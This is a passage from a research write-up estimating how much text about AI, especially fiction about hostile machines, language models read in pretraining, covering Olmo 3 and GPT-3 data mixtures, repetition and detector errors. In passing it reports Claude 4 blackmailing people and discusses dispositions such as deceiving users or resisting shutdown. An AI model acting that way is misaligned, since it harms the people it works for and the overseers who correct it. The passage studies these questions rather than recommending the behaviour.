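Each specialised mixture did best on its own target. A developer who also tested creative writing would probably give novels and short stories more weight, and as a side effect their model would train on more fiction about AI.

In *Olmix*, Chen and colleagues relaxed the limit on repetition from two epochs to three, four, five and finally no limit, and looked at how the best mixture changed. The weight of software development rose at each step and the weight of literature fell. Their explanation is that literature got much of its weight under the tight limits only because the more useful topics had run out of text.

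If that is right, the length of a training run affects how much fiction a model is trained on. In the formula for the limit, doubling $T$ has the same effect as halving $k$. A longer run on the same pool uses up the software pages sooner and leaves a larger share for literature.

### Topics where AI text sits

Olmo 3's developers sorted web pages into the 24 topics defined by Wettig and colleagues, none of which is artificial intelligence. Fiction about AI should mostly fall under literature, entertainment and games, while commentary on AI is spread over science and technology, software, politics and probably several others.

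*Olmo 3* shows the topic weights in a chart and names only science and software development as large gainers. Since the weights must sum to 1, other topics must have lost share. Technical explanations of AI therefore probably gained share relative to novels and film pages, but the size of the shift is harder to judge. The developers released both the pool and the mix, so anyone with enough storage could measure the shift by counting each topic's tokens in both.

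The program that assigned the topics also makes mistakes, which matter more for AI stories than for most writing. On a test set, it correctly identified 72% of the literature pages and put the rest under other topics. A story about a computer could easily be put under science or software. It would then be sampled more often, because the developers raised the weights of those topics to include more textbooks and programming guides.

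Olmo 3's developers divided the web pages by topic only, so format had no weight of its own. A short story, a review and a forum thread about the same film would all count under one topic, and only their quality scores would distinguish them.

### Repeating the best pages

Those quality scores can matter more than the topic. Within each topic, the developers ranked the pages by the score from their classifier and cut the ranking into 20 equal tiers. They threw away the bottom 40% and then let the number of readings rise with quality, up to a maximum of seven. If $x$ is a page's position in the ranking, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best, the number of readings is

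$$f(x) = C (x - 0.4)^p \, e^{\lambda (x - 0.4)} \quad \text{for } x \ge 0.4$$

and zero below that. The developers chose $C$, $p$ and $\lambda$ separately for every topic so that the average of $f$ over all its pages gave the number of epochs that the topic needed.

Here is an invented curve with $p = 3$ and $\lambda = 0$, for a topic that gets the web average of 0.55 epochs, so $C$ is about 17.

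| Position in the quality ranking | Average readings |
|---|---|
| Bottom 40% | 0 |
| 50–55% | 0.03 |
| 70–75% | 0.6 |
| 85–90% | 1.8 |
| Top 5% | 3.2 |

The example curve in *Olmo 3* is steeper, with the top 5% of pages read seven times. That is a ceiling for pages in favoured topics, and the best pages in an average topic were read fewer times. The top tenth of the web pages holds 1.32 trillion of the pool's 8.14 trillion tokens, or 16%, because better-scoring pages tend to be longer. The top 5% must then hold roughly 8%. Reading that much text seven times would take 0.57 times as many tokens as the pool holds, which is slightly more than all the web text in the mix.

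As a result, two pages about AI can get very different exposure. A careful explanation of neural networks could be in the top tier and be repeated several times in training, while an angry thread about whether AI will take people's jobs could easily be in the bottom 40% and be left out. An estimate of exposure therefore needs a separate $a_s$ for each tier.

The developers had good evidence that the curve beats a simple cutoff. They trained 1-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens each, with the data scaled down so that pages repeated as often as they would in the full-length run. The scores are again in bits per byte:

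| Pages used | Times each is repeated | Question answering | Mathematics | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 50% | 1.1 | 1.042 | 0.863 | 0.943 |
| Top 30% | 1.8 | 1.031 | 0.870 | 0.880 |
| Top 10% | 5.6 | 1.041 | 0.858 | 0.939 |
| Top 5% | 11.1 | 1.065 | 0.843 | 0.930 |
| Olmo 3's curve | varies | 1.000 | 0.740 | 0.719 |

The curve gave the best results on all three groups of tasks, by a wide margin in mathematics and code. More developers will probably adopt something like it. If they do, a single epoch count for web text will become less useful for estimating how often a model sees any particular page.

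### Repeating the pages that lasted

A developer can use a page's history instead of a classifier's score to decide what to repeat. *K2-V2* (2025) describes a 70-billion-parameter open model from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, trained on about 12 trillion tokens before midtraining. Its developers also removed duplicates from the whole web collection first, so that any later repetition would be deliberate. They recommend repeating documents according to signs of quality, and they call the number of years a document has stayed online a simple but effective sign.

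This fits the experiment by Penedo and colleagues, in which deduplication removed better text than it kept. Olmo 3's developers also saw a high number of copies as a weak sign of quality. They accepted losing that information when they deduplicated, and relied on their classifier to choose what to repeat.

Persistence and classifier scores favour different writing about AI. An essay from 2010 that people still link to scores high on persistence, however it is written. A chatbot tutorial from last year is too new for that but may get a very high classifier score. Repeating documents by persistence should therefore tilt a model towards older ideas about AI, including many that predate chatbots.

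### A much-copied essay

Suppose an essay on the dangers of AI has been online for years, and sixty crawls have captured the original page with identical text each time. Nine other sites reposted the full essay, each with its own short introduction, and ten crawls captured each repost. The raw collection then holds 150 copies in ten slightly different versions.

A developer who compares every document with every other would keep one copy, while Olmo 3's steps would keep about eight. Exact matching would reduce the 150 copies to the ten versions. Near-duplicate matching runs separately within each of 32 parts of the data, so it would remove only one or two of these versions if documents are assigned to parts at random. The search for repeated passages runs separately within each of 57 parts and would remove perhaps one more. The remaining copies have nearly the same text, so they should get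 similar quality scores.

| Treatment | Copies in the pool | Expected readings |
|---|---|---|
| No deduplication, one pass | 150 | 150 |
| One copy kept, one pass | 1 | 1 |
| One copy kept, then repeated for its persistence with a weight of 3 to 10 | 1 | 3–10 |
| Olmo 3's steps, essay in the bottom 40% | 8 | 0 |
| Olmo 3's steps, essay in the 70–75% tier of the invented curve | 8 | 5 |
| Olmo 3's steps, essay in the top tier of the invented curve | 8 | 26 |
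| Olmo 3's steps, essay in a top tier with seven readings | 8 | 56 |

The limit of seven applies to each copy separately, so copies that deduplication missed multiply with the repeats that the developers added. An essay in a top tier could appear 56 times in training under a recipe that supposedly allows no more than seven. A lower-scoring essay with the same history could be left out entirely, and the recipe's published totals would look the same in both cases.

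### Midtraining

After the main phase, Olmo 3 trained on another 100 billion tokens of more selective text. The developers picked these sources by trial. For a typical candidate dataset, they trained a model on 5 billion tokens of it mixed with 5 billion tokens of web text, and compared the result with a model that got 10 billion tokens of web text. Promising datasets then went into full-length trial mixes, over five rounds. This is the final composition in *Olmo 3*, grouped by kind:

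| Kind of text | Share of midtraining |
|---|---|
| Web pages | 27.4% |
| Code | 20.0% |
| Synthetic mathematics | 19.2% |
| Synthetic questions and answers | 13.9% |
| Reasoning traces | 8.3% |
| Instructions with responses | 6.1% |
| Academic PDFs | 5.0% |

About 58% of this text is synthetic, counting the half of the code that a model had rewritten. Very little of the synthetic part can be stories or commentary. The developers took Reddit posts and comments from academic forums and had GPT-4o mini turn even these into multiple-choice questions, which removes most of the original argument.

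Most of the web pages come from the top tenth of the main web pool by quality. The developers returned to the natural balance of topics for these pages because the optimised balance brought no improvement at this stage. Literature therefore regains its usual share of this part of the mix, but the effect on any one story is tiny, because the developers drew only 22.4 billion tokens from a pool of 1.32 trillion. Each eligible page had less than a 2% chance of being included.

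The reasoning traces, in which an AI system works through a problem step by step, are a borderline case of AI narrative because they show an AI acting but rarely discuss AI. Many come from commercial models such as GPT-4.1. Counting them would add about 8 billion tokens to an estimate of AI narrative, so anyone who publishes one should specify whether it includes them.

A short training stage can still greatly change how much text a model sees from a small source. Olmo 3's midtraining included 3.0 billion tokens of reading-comprehension questions that a model had generated from Wikipedia passages. The main phase was 59 times as long but included only 2.5 billion tokens of Wikipedia. Midtraining therefore more than doubled the amount of Wikipedia-based text in Olmo 3's training.

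The general formula adds up the stages. If stage $m$ has $T_m$ tokens and gives a source the weight $w_{s,m}$, the total number of readings is

$$r_s = \frac{\sum_m w_{s,m} T_m}{U_s}$$

If Olmo 3's training data included a collection of 1 billion tokens of essays about AI at Wikipedia's weight of 0.04%, the model would train on the collection about 2.4 times in the main phase. A weight of 5% in midtraining would add five passes. Olmo 3's third stage, which trained it to handle long documents, took 66% of its text from the midtraining mix. For the smaller model, that stage would add another 1.7 passes, for a total of about nine. The essays would still make up only about 0.15% of all the text the model trained on.

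Text that a model sees late in training may also affect it more than text it sees early. *Olmo 3* cites research suggesting that models memorise most strongly near the end of training, so its developers concentrated on removing test questions from the later stages.

Merging models makes it unclear how many times a model has read a text. For the 32-billion-parameter version, the developers ran midtraining twice from the same starting point, with the data in a different order, and averaged the two resulting models. Each of the two read the midtraining text once. The merged model can be counted as having read it once or twice, so any reported count should state which convention it uses.

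Midtraining can be a substantial share of training. According to the *Olmo 3* paper, K2-V2 had been trained on 12.3 trillion tokens after its main phase and 15 trillion by the end. Its later stages made up 18% of its training, compared with about 2.5% for the smaller Olmo 3 model. One percent of K2-V2's later stages is 27 billion tokens, enough to repeat the imaginary collection of essays 27 times.

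Reflection's Beam has a similar emphasis to Olmo 3. According to *Beam Model Technical Report*, Reflection trained it on 23.8 trillion tokens in the main phase and then put it through two stages of midtraining. The first stage covers science and niche knowledge, competitive programming, software engineering and command-line use. The developers built midtraining on data whose correctness they could verify. A story about a robot has no correct answer to check, so this selection should lower the share of AI fiction in the late stages of training unless a developer adds some on purpose.

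### Closed models

Outsiders cannot do any of these calculations for a model whose developer keeps the recipe secret. *K2-V2* states that the data compositions of frontier models have increasingly become "black boxes" as the models have become more powerful. The developers of many models that anyone can download also keep their data secret. *Olmo 3* notes that research on reinforcement learning has mostly relied on open-weight models whose developers do not reveal the pretraining or midtraining data.

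OpenAI's table for GPT-3 is a poor guide to its current models. It describes a run of 300 billion tokens, and the weights in Olmo 3's run, which was 20 times as long, are very different. Without a mixture table, outsiders can at best borrow weights from published recipes and report the whole range. For books, that range goes from no separate source in Olmo 3 to 16% in GPT-3. If a closed model trained on 10 trillion tokens, and 1% of book text is AI narrative as in the toy case, its book collections supplied between zero and 16 billion tokens of AI narrative. The true figure could be higher, because a closed developer may have bought or scanned far more books than any open project can use.

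The same gap keeps outsiders from testing Kutasov and colleagues' explanation of Claude 4's blackmail. Anthropic has the mixture weights and could measure how much science fiction the model was trained on, and at which stage. Outside researchers would have to guess the size of the book collection, its weight and its number of epochs.

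## What a repeated reading is worth

Effective exposure counts a model's third reading of a page the same as its first, but the model usually learns less from the third. Training adjusts the model's parameters to reduce its errors in predicting the next token. After one reading, the model predicts the page slightly better, so there is less error to correct on the next reading.

A model also learns different things from repeats than from new text. If it reads three different stories about a treacherous computer, it can get better at predicting all three by learning what they have in common, such as how these plots tend to go. If it reads one story three times instead, it can improve by memorizing the exact words, which helps little with any other text.

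### The discount formula

*Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues, 2023) measures how quickly repeats lose value. The researchers trained more than 400 models, with 10 million to 9 billion parameters, on parts of the C4 web corpus. Some models read a large part once, while others read a smaller part many times, up to 1,500, in a new order each time. The researchers then compared the models' loss (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) on held-out text that the models had not trained on. A model with 8.7 billion parameters that read 44 billion tokens four times had a loss only 0.5% higher than that of a model of the same size that read 178 billion different tokens once.

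They also fitted a formula for $D'$, the amount of new text that would be worth as much as the repeated text:

$$D' = U + U R^* \left(1 - e^{-R/R^*}\right)$$

Here $U$ is the number of unique tokens and $R$ is the number of repeats after the first reading, so four epochs means $R = 3$. The constant $R^*$ controls how slowly repeats lose value, and its best fit was about 15.4. At that value, each repeat is worth about 94% as much as the one before, and a text, however often it is repeated, is worth at most 16.4 times its length in new text.

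GPT-3's developers listed 3.4 epochs for Wikipedia, so $R$ is 2.4:

$$\frac{D'}{U} = 1 + 15.4 \left(1 - e^{-2.4/15.4}\right) = 3.2$$

Those 3.4 readings were worth about as much as reading 3.2 different encyclopedias of the same size and kind once each. For a page that Olmo 3 read seven times, the maximum its recipe allows, $R$ is 6 and the readings were worth about as much as reading 6.0 different pages once each.

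| Readings | Worth in new text | Average value of a repeat |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.97 | 97% |
| 3.4 (GPT-3's Wikipedia) | 3.2 | 93% |
| 4 | 3.7 | 91% |
| 7 (Olmo 3's maximum) | 6.0 | 83% |
| 16 | 10.6 | 64% |
| 40 | 15.2 | 36% |
| 56 (the much-copied essay) | 16.0 | 27% |

The fourth reading on its own is worth 85% of a first reading, and the fortieth is worth 8%. If the formula is right, repeated readings lose little value at the number of repeats developers plan, but they lose a lot for texts with many copies that deduplication missed. These values are only approximate for GPT-3 and Olmo 3, because their developers repeated some sources more than others, whereas Muennighoff and colleagues always repeated a model's entire training text.

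### Repeats that do harm

In the formula, the value of a repeat can shrink towards zero but never become negative, although in practice repeats can make a model worse. Hernandez, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data*, trained models on 100 billion tokens each, of which 90% were new and 10% were repeats of a small subset. A model with 800 million parameters that read a subset of 100 million tokens 100 times performed only about as well as a model half its size trained without repeated data.

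Repeating the subset a few times or a very large number of times did little damage. The researchers suspect that at numbers in between, the model is just able to memorise the subset and uses much of its capacity doing so. Repetition did the most harm to copying, which they tested on the first paragraph of *Harry Potter*, pasted 11 times in a row. When only 3% of the training text was repeated, at the most harmful number of repeats, some models did as badly on this test as models a third of their size, although their general loss was hardly affected.

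Muennighoff and colleagues also had runs in which loss rose partway through training, including some with 44 epochs, and their formula greatly underestimates the loss in these runs. *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026) also reports that loss rose after too many repeats, whereas a discount formula predicts that it will level off. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) instead gives repeats a benefit and a separate penalty. The penalty grows faster than the number of repeats, and it rises more steeply for larger models and smaller pools.

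The most direct measurement comes from Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*. For each of five model sizes, from 23 million to 361 million parameters, they trained models on different amounts of new text and plotted the loss. They then trained models on repeated text and used the plot to find how much new text would have given the same loss. A second reading was worth 87–102% as much as new text. The average value of a repeat fell to half after about

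$$2.7 \times (D/N)^{0.24}$$

epochs, where $D$ is the number of training tokens and $N$ the number of parameters. That is four or five epochs for models with up to 20 training tokens per parameter, and about ten for models with 300. Muennighoff and colleagues' formula doesn't reach half until about 25 epochs.

At 300 tokens per parameter, eight readings of a text were worth about as much as one reading of new text 5.5 times as long, compared with 6.6 times under the older formula. At 5 tokens per parameter, eight readings were worth no more than one. But these models were small, and Chai and Xiong trained them without weight decay, a common technique that makes repetition less harmful. Repeated readings could well lose less of their value in a large commercial model. We still treat the values in the table above as the optimistic end of the range, especially beyond about ten readings.

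The timing of repeats also matters. When models read each part of the training text several times in a row, loss was up to 0.46 bits per byte higher than when the same repeats were spread over the run. Changing the order of the parts within each epoch made almost no difference. A developer who adds a collection of AI stories should therefore mix the repeats in with other text.

### Repeating one small source

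A collection of AI stories would be a small source in a very large mixture. Sedova and colleagues studied this situation in more than 2,000 training runs, with models of 101 million to 805 million parameters. In their main experiments, each model trained on German text from a pool of 50 million to 1 billion tokens and as much English web text as the run needed. They varied the weight of the German text and measured the loss on held-out German.

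If the weight was too high for the pool, German loss fell at first and then rose. The best number of readings increased with longer training and reached 15 to 20, far above the four epochs that many developers treat as a limit. The researchers think the constant supply of new English text keeps the model from overfitting the German. French, Swahili and mathematical web pages gave similar results.

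Small pools benefited from more repetition than large ones. In experiments with two scarce sources, Wikipedia and scientific papers, the best repetition count was about 30 for the smallest pools and under 7 for pools 25 times as large. A fairly wide range of counts did almost as well as the best one.

Their formula for this case applies the discount only to the scarce source:

$$D_{\text{eff}} = (1 - h)\, D_{\text{total}} + \tau D'$$

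$D_{\text{total}}$ is the length of training, $h$ is the scarce source's weight, $D'$ is its discounted size from a formula like the one above, and $\tau$ is the value of one of its tokens relative to a token of general text. Sedova and colleagues tested the formula by using it to choose weights and calculating how much training each choice wasted compared with the best weight. The median waste was 26% of the training tokens. A formula that discounted the whole mixture together wasted 47%, and one with no discount wasted 88%.

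They also found that adding slightly worse text can be better than repeating the best text. A model that repeated the top 1% of web pages by quality score reached a loss of 2.80 after 30 billion tokens, while one that used the pages between the 90th and 99th percentiles reached 2.33. If AI stories follow the same pattern, a developer who wants a model to learn from them would do better with a large collection of uneven quality than with a few excellent stories repeated many times.

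Studies seem to disagree about whether larger models can take more repetition. In *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining*, Wang and Kanamori (2026) gave every model the same 100-million-token pool, which made up 80% of each model's training text. On a collection of mathematical and scientific text, 16 readings beat 8 for a model with 50 million parameters. For a model with 520 million, 8 readings beat 16 in all 12 paired comparisons and needed half as much training. But in *Scaling Domain Data Repetition in LLM Pretraining*, Li, Gu and colleagues (2026) found that the best number of readings rises slightly with model size.

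The difference is that Li and colleagues gave larger models larger pools and longer training. Chai and Xiong found that the cost of repetition depends on

$$z = \frac{R N}{U}$$

which grows with model size only if the pool stays the same. When they fixed the pool at 1 billion tokens, the best number of epochs fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to about 4 for one with 2 billion. When the pool grew in proportion to the model, the best number on web text stayed near 4. The fixed pool is the better comparison for well-known AI fiction, because nobody can write more early Asimov stories for a larger model. Larger models should therefore benefit from fewer repeats of these texts, although longer training pushes the other way.

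How much repetition fiction can take is less clear. Li and colleagues found a best count of about 5 for mathematics and lower counts for Wikipedia, code and medical text. Across those four, text that was easier to predict could take more repeats. Chai and Xiong found roughly the opposite across seven sources. Results for code, the most predictable source, got much worse by the sixteenth reading, while results for books did not get worse. The finding for books is encouraging for novels, but it comes from a model with only 59 million parameters.

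### Why small experiments choose the wrong weights

Developers often choose mixture weights by training on a small number of tokens and assuming that the best weights will also suit the full run. That assumption fails when a source is scarce, because a short run repeats it less than the full run will. Zhou, Alazraki and colleagues (2026), in *Repetition Mismatch*, measured how large the error can be.

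The researchers mixed WikiText, a set of good Wikipedia articles with 117 million tokens, with web pages from FineWeb. The full run was 3.74 billion tokens, and they also tried runs a half, a quarter, an eighth and a sixteenth as long. At each length they varied the WikiText weight in steps of about 5 percentage points to find the one with the lowest loss on held-out WikiText. They then repeated the experiment with the WikiText pool cut by the same fraction as the run, so that a given weight always meant the same number of readings.

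For their largest model, with 1.17 billion parameters, the best weights were:

| Training tokens | Best WikiText weight, whole pool | Readings at that weight | Best WikiText weight, pool cut to match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 234M | 100% | 2.0 | 5% |
| 468M | 70% | 2.8 | 5% |
| 935M | 30% | 2.4 | 15% |
| 1.87B | 30% | 4.8 | 15% |
| 3.74B (full run) | 15% | 4.8 | 15% |

The shortest run suggests training only on WikiText, which means reading it twice in that run but 32 times in the full one. When the WikiText pool is cut so that the short run repeats it as often as the full run would, the shortest run suggests a weight of 5%. That is 10 percentage points from the best weight instead of 85. Zhou and colleagues found similar results when they replaced WikiText with PubMed, a collection of biomedical abstracts.

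The correction made the shortest run's prediction worse for a model with 30 million parameters. The best count for that model was about 24 readings, and the reduced pool probably held too little text to learn from. For the largest model, extrapolating from four uncorrected runs was eventually more accurate, but together those runs used 94% as many tokens as the full run. With three sources instead of two, a single corrected run was no longer enough. Zhou and colleagues didn't test the models on web text, so the "best" weight is best only for predicting WikiText or PubMed.

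Olmo 3's developers faced a version of this problem because their small test models never used up a source. The cap on epochs ruled out extreme weights but could not show which weight below the cap was best. Anyone testing how much AI fiction to add to a model's training data could make the same mistake. A weight that works in a short trial may mean dozens of readings of each story in the full run, unless the trial uses a proportionally smaller collection.

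### Recall of facts

These results all measure prediction loss, and repetition can affect other outcomes differently. A model can get better at predicting encyclopedia articles in general and still be unable to recall a particular fact from one.

*Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) compared how often facts occurred in the training data of OLMo, an earlier model in the Olmo family, with how reliably the model recalled them. After about 1.7 trillion tokens, the correlation between the logarithm of a fact's frequency and the probability of correct recall was 0.93. The relationship is logarithmic, so going from 10 mentions to 100 helps about as much as going from 100 to 1,000. These mentions come from many documents with different wording, so the result can't be used to estimate the effect of 100 copies of one document.

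The gaps between mentions matter too. *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?* (2024) concludes that a model gradually forgets a fact after each mention. If the next mention comes too late, the model has already lost what it gained and may never be able to produce the fact. The same 100 mentions could therefore be enough in a short training run but too far apart in a long one. A model should easily learn that HAL kills most of the crew in *2001*, but it might never learn the plot of an obscure robot story that appears in its training data.

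### Varied wording

Models usually learn a fact better from several different wordings than from several exact copies. The same 2024 paper found that models forgot facts more slowly when they had read paraphrases instead of duplicates. *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?* (2026) found that performance improved with verbatim repeats up to about 20 exposures and then fell sharply, while with paraphrases it kept improving up to about 40 exposures.

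That benefit appeared only in models with at least 7 billion parameters, and paraphrases slightly harmed a model with 1 billion. It also depended on batch size, the number of training examples a model processes before each update. With large batches, verbatim repeats did nearly as well as paraphrases overall, though not on tests of individual facts. The paper suggests that batch size explains why earlier studies disagreed, since one that found paraphrases harmful used a batch size of 2,048 and one that found them helpful used 96.

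Varied wording can also protect what a model has already learned. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) taught 20 invented facts, one after another, to Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model. Afterward, the model correctly answered 36.8% of questions about the first 19 facts if it had learned each fact from varied examples, but 2.9% if it had learned from repeated statements. This was fine-tuning, meaning further training of a finished model, so the numbers may not apply to the main training run.

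The form of the text also matters, so rewording a statement is not always enough. In *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It* (2026), models read invented facts as plain statements and then had to produce them in another form, such as an item in a list. When all the facts were plain statements, the models never succeeded. When 5% of the facts appeared in forms that request an answer, the models could list 38% of the facts they had read only as statements. When the same 5% appeared as reworded statements instead, they could list 0.3%.

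Something similar could be true of AI narrative. An essay that describes how AIs deceive people and a transcript in which an AI deceives someone might have different effects on a model's behavior, even if their point is the same. This is a guess, since these experiments tested only facts, but it is a good reason to count different forms of AI text separately.

Repeating data can work better than adding variety. *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) fine-tuned models on long worked solutions to problems. With the same number of training updates, repeating a small set of solutions gave better results than a single pass over a larger set. Repetition also made the smaller Olmo 3 model forget less of its general knowledge. A discount on repeated readings that holds for pretraining can therefore be badly wrong at a later stage of training.

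### Which count to use

The right count depends on what we want to know:

| Question | Count to use |
|---|---|
| How much of the training went to AI narrative? | All tokens, including every repeat |
| Could the model recite a famous passage? | Readings of that exact passage |
| How well will the model predict new stories of the same kind? | Unique documents, measured in tokens, with repeats discounted |
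| Will the model recall a claim about AI and be able to use it? | Distinct wordings of the claim, grouped by form |

Whether a model will behave like the AIs it reads about depends on its dispositions, or tendencies to act in certain ways, such as deceiving users or resisting shutdown. None of these papers estimates how much a repeated reading affects dispositions compared with a first reading. A tenth reading of the same story might strengthen a disposition as much as the first did, or it might add nothing.

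An estimate of how much AI narrative a model reads should therefore give both total and unique tokens. For the imaginary collection of essays that a model read nine times, the total is 9 billion tokens, of which 1 billion are unique. Muennighoff and colleagues' formula gives 7.2 billion, but that figure reflects the effect of repetition on prediction loss, and we shouldn't use it to measure how strongly the essays affect the model's behaviour.

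## Estimating exposure to AI narratives

The exposure formula still needs $a_s$, the fraction of each source's tokens that are AI narrative. Mixture tables don't include it, so an outsider has to measure it or assume a value.

### Deciding what to count

"Text about AI" can mean several things, and the estimate depends heavily on which one a researcher picks.

| Category | An example that belongs | An example that doesn't |
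|---|---|---|
| Any mention of AI | An advertisement for "AI-powered" accounting software | A bread recipe |
| AI as an actor | An essay on why chatbots flatter their users | The accounting advertisement |
| AI acting against people | A plot summary in which HAL kills the crew | A story about a robot that nurses a patient |

Each category contains the one below it. We have been calling text with AI as an actor "AI narrative". To test whether stories about hostile machines make models hostile, researchers need the bottom row and should also record whether each text is fiction, news, argument or a transcript.

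The next choice is whether to count whole documents or passages. Tice and colleagues print part of a podcast transcript that their filter for AI text removed. Most of the extract advertises a free course on networking. At the end, a guest predicts that humans would always be at war with an equally intelligent species. Counting the whole transcript as AI narrative would greatly overstate the amount. A simple solution is to pick random positions in the source and label the few hundred words around each one. This weights documents by length, so the result is a share of tokens.

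### Measuring a detector's errors

AI narrative is too rare to count by reading alone, so a researcher needs a detector, which can be anything from a list of keywords to a trained classifier. Precision is the fraction of the flagged text that really belongs to the category. Recall is the fraction of the category that the detector flags. If a detector with precision $P$ and recall $R$ flags a fraction $g$ of a source's tokens, then

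$$a_s = \frac{g \times P}{R}$$

Suppose a detector flags 1% of a web pool. A researcher labels 500 flagged passages and finds 75 AI narratives, so precision is 15% and the flagged narratives make up 0.15% of the pool. The researcher then labels 5,000 unflagged passages and finds three narratives. That rate is only 0.06%, but unflagged text is 99% of the pool, so the missed narratives add about 0.06% of the pool. AI narratives therefore make up about 0.21% of the pool, and the detector's recall is about 72%.

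Most of the uncertainty comes from those three passages. With a count that small, the true rate could be anywhere from a fifth of the observed rate to nearly three times it, which puts $a_s$ between 0.16% and 0.32%. Most of the labelling effort is therefore best used on text that the detector did not flag.

Precision also depends on how common the category is in the text being tested. Hamilton and Mimno (2026), in *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, trained a classifier to recognise fiction and tested it on 400 texts, half of them fiction. Its precision was 0.75 and its recall 0.98. It must therefore have flagged about 196 of the 200 fiction texts and 65 of the 200 non-fiction texts, or roughly a third. With the same error rates, it would flag 34% of the texts in a source where 2% are fiction, and only about 6% of the flagged texts would be fiction. The problem is smaller for Hamilton and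 Mimno because they used the classifier to find stories among web pages already labelled as literature, where fiction is much more common, but it would be severe for anyone who assumed a precision of 0.75 for a whole crawl.

A detector's errors can also differ between sources. A keyword list might work well on news but badly on novels, which may refer to an AI character only by name. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) addresses a similar problem in estimating how much of the web is machine-written, and its method would also apply here. The researchers used several detectors and corrected for false alarms and misses. They let the error rates differ between groups of pages and carried the uncertainty in those rates through to the final estimates.

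### From a density to an exposure

If a developer has released the text a model was actually trained on, or a random sample of it, that text is the best place to count AI narratives because it already reflects the repeats and mixture weights. Exposure is then the density of AI narratives times the number of tokens in the training run. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) counted harmful text this way. They took 500 billion tokens of Olmo 3's main training mix, about 500 million documents, and used a classifier to rate each document from 0 (safe) to 5 (very harmful). Documents rated 3 or higher held 27.6 billion tokens, or 5.5%. If that sample is representative, the full mix of 5.93 trillion tokens has about 330 billion tokens of such text. The same method could be used to estimate exposure to AI narratives, with a classifier that detects them.

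If only the pools are available, the researcher has to count the AI narrative text in each pool, multiply that count by the number of epochs for that source in each training stage, and add up the results.

Multiplying a phrase count by a dataset's epochs can easily count the repeats twice, because the search index may already include them. The public search index of the Pile covers 1,308 billion bytes, which is close to the Pile's size with repeats (1,346 billion bytes, or 1,254 GiB) and far above its size without them (886 billion bytes, or 825 GiB). A phrase count from that index therefore already includes the second and third copies of Wikipedia. A model's exposure is this count times the number of passes the model made through the Pile, not times the epochs in the Pile's table.

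The result should be a range, usually one wide enough to allow for errors shared across sources. Independent errors in the sources' densities partly cancel when the densities are added up. But if the definition was too broad, or the detector misses a common kind of story, every density is wrong in the same direction and the errors don't cancel.

### An estimate for GPT-3

OpenAI never released GPT-3's training text, so the densities of text about AI used here are assumptions: 0.2% for Common Crawl and Wikipedia, 0.5% for WebText2 and 1% for books. The pool sizes and weights come from OpenAI's mixture table. The estimate covers a single training stage, so it doesn't need a sum across stages.

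| Source | Assumed density | AI narrative in the pool | Part of the pool's total | AI narrative in training | Part of the training total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | 0.2% | 820M | 52% | 360M | 30% |
| WebText2 | 0.5% | 95M | 6% | 330M | 28% |
| Books1 | 1% | 120M | 8% | 240M | 20% |
| Books2 | 1% | 550M | 35% | 240M | 20% |
| Wikipedia | 0.2% | 6M | 0.4% | 18M | 1.5% |
| Total | | 1,591M | | 1,188M | |

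Under these assumptions, GPT-3 was trained on about 1.2 billion tokens of AI narrative, as much text as 9,000 novels. About 820 million of those tokens were unique. The rest were repeats, nearly all from WebText2 and Books1.

OpenAI's weights raised the overall density of AI narrative only slightly, from 0.32% of the pool to 0.39% of the training text (1.188 billion tokens divided by 303 billion, since the rounded weights add up to 101%). They changed the makeup of the AI text much more. Pages that Reddit users had linked to rose from 6% of it to 28%, while ordinary web pages fell from 52% to 30%. Books stayed at about 40% because a gain in Books1 offset a loss in Books2.

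The small overall rise depends on the assumption about WebText2:

| Assumed density of WebText2 | AI narrative in training | Share of the pool | Share of training | WebText2's part of the training total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 0.99B | 0.31% | 0.33% | 13% |
| 0.5% | 1.19B | 0.32% | 0.39% | 28% |
| 1% | 1.52B | 0.34% | 0.50% | 43% |
| 2% | 2.18B | 0.38% | 0.72% | 61% |

The weights make almost no difference if WebText2 is no richer in AI narrative than the rest of the web, but they nearly double AI narrative's share if WebText2's density is 2%. Reddit has many users who like technology and science fiction, so a density above 0.5% wouldn't be surprising. A researcher with time to measure only one source should probably choose OpenWebText2, the Pile's rebuilt version of WebText2.

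The total also depends on the density of AI narrative in books, and doubling it would add 480 million tokens. *Generative AI & Fictionality* (2026) cites a count by Alex Reisner in *The Atlantic*, which found that about a third of the roughly 170,000 books used to train Meta's LLaMA were fiction. If GPT-3's books were similar and all their AI narrative was in the fiction, a density of 1% would mean that 3% of the fiction was about AI systems acting. That would require one novel in 33 to be entirely about a robot or thinking computer, or one in 11 to be about one for a third of its length. This seems high to us, though non-fiction about AI would supply some of the narrative. A density of 0.5% would lower the total to 0.95 billion tokens.

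If every density could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction, GPT-3's exposure was between 0.6 and 2.4 billion tokens. If the errors are independent, the likely range narrows to about 0.85 to 1.9 billion.

### A real count, from a blocklist

The best published count comes from Tice and colleagues, who wrote a blocklist to remove text about AI from the data for one of their experimental models. The blocklist flagged 9.30% of a 500-billion-token portion of DCLM's web text and 7.88% of a 50-billion-token midtraining mix.

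The blocklist has 685 terms in nine categories:

| Category | Terms | Examples | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fictional AIs | 32 | HAL 9000, Skynet | Flags the document at once |
| AI safety organisations | 29 | Redwood Research | Flags the document at once |
| AI companies | 9 | OpenAI, DeepMind | Flags the document at once |
| General AI terms | 151 | RLHF, transformer | Flags the document at once |
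| Intelligent entities | 128 | robot, autonomous system | Needs a term from one of the rows below |
| Negative verbs | 172 | kills, deceives | Needs an intelligent entity |
| Negative adjectives | 112 | dangerous, evil | Needs an intelligent entity |
| Negative nouns | 19 | goals, consciousness | Needs an intelligent entity |
| Terms for extreme risks | 33 | extinction | Needs an intelligent entity |

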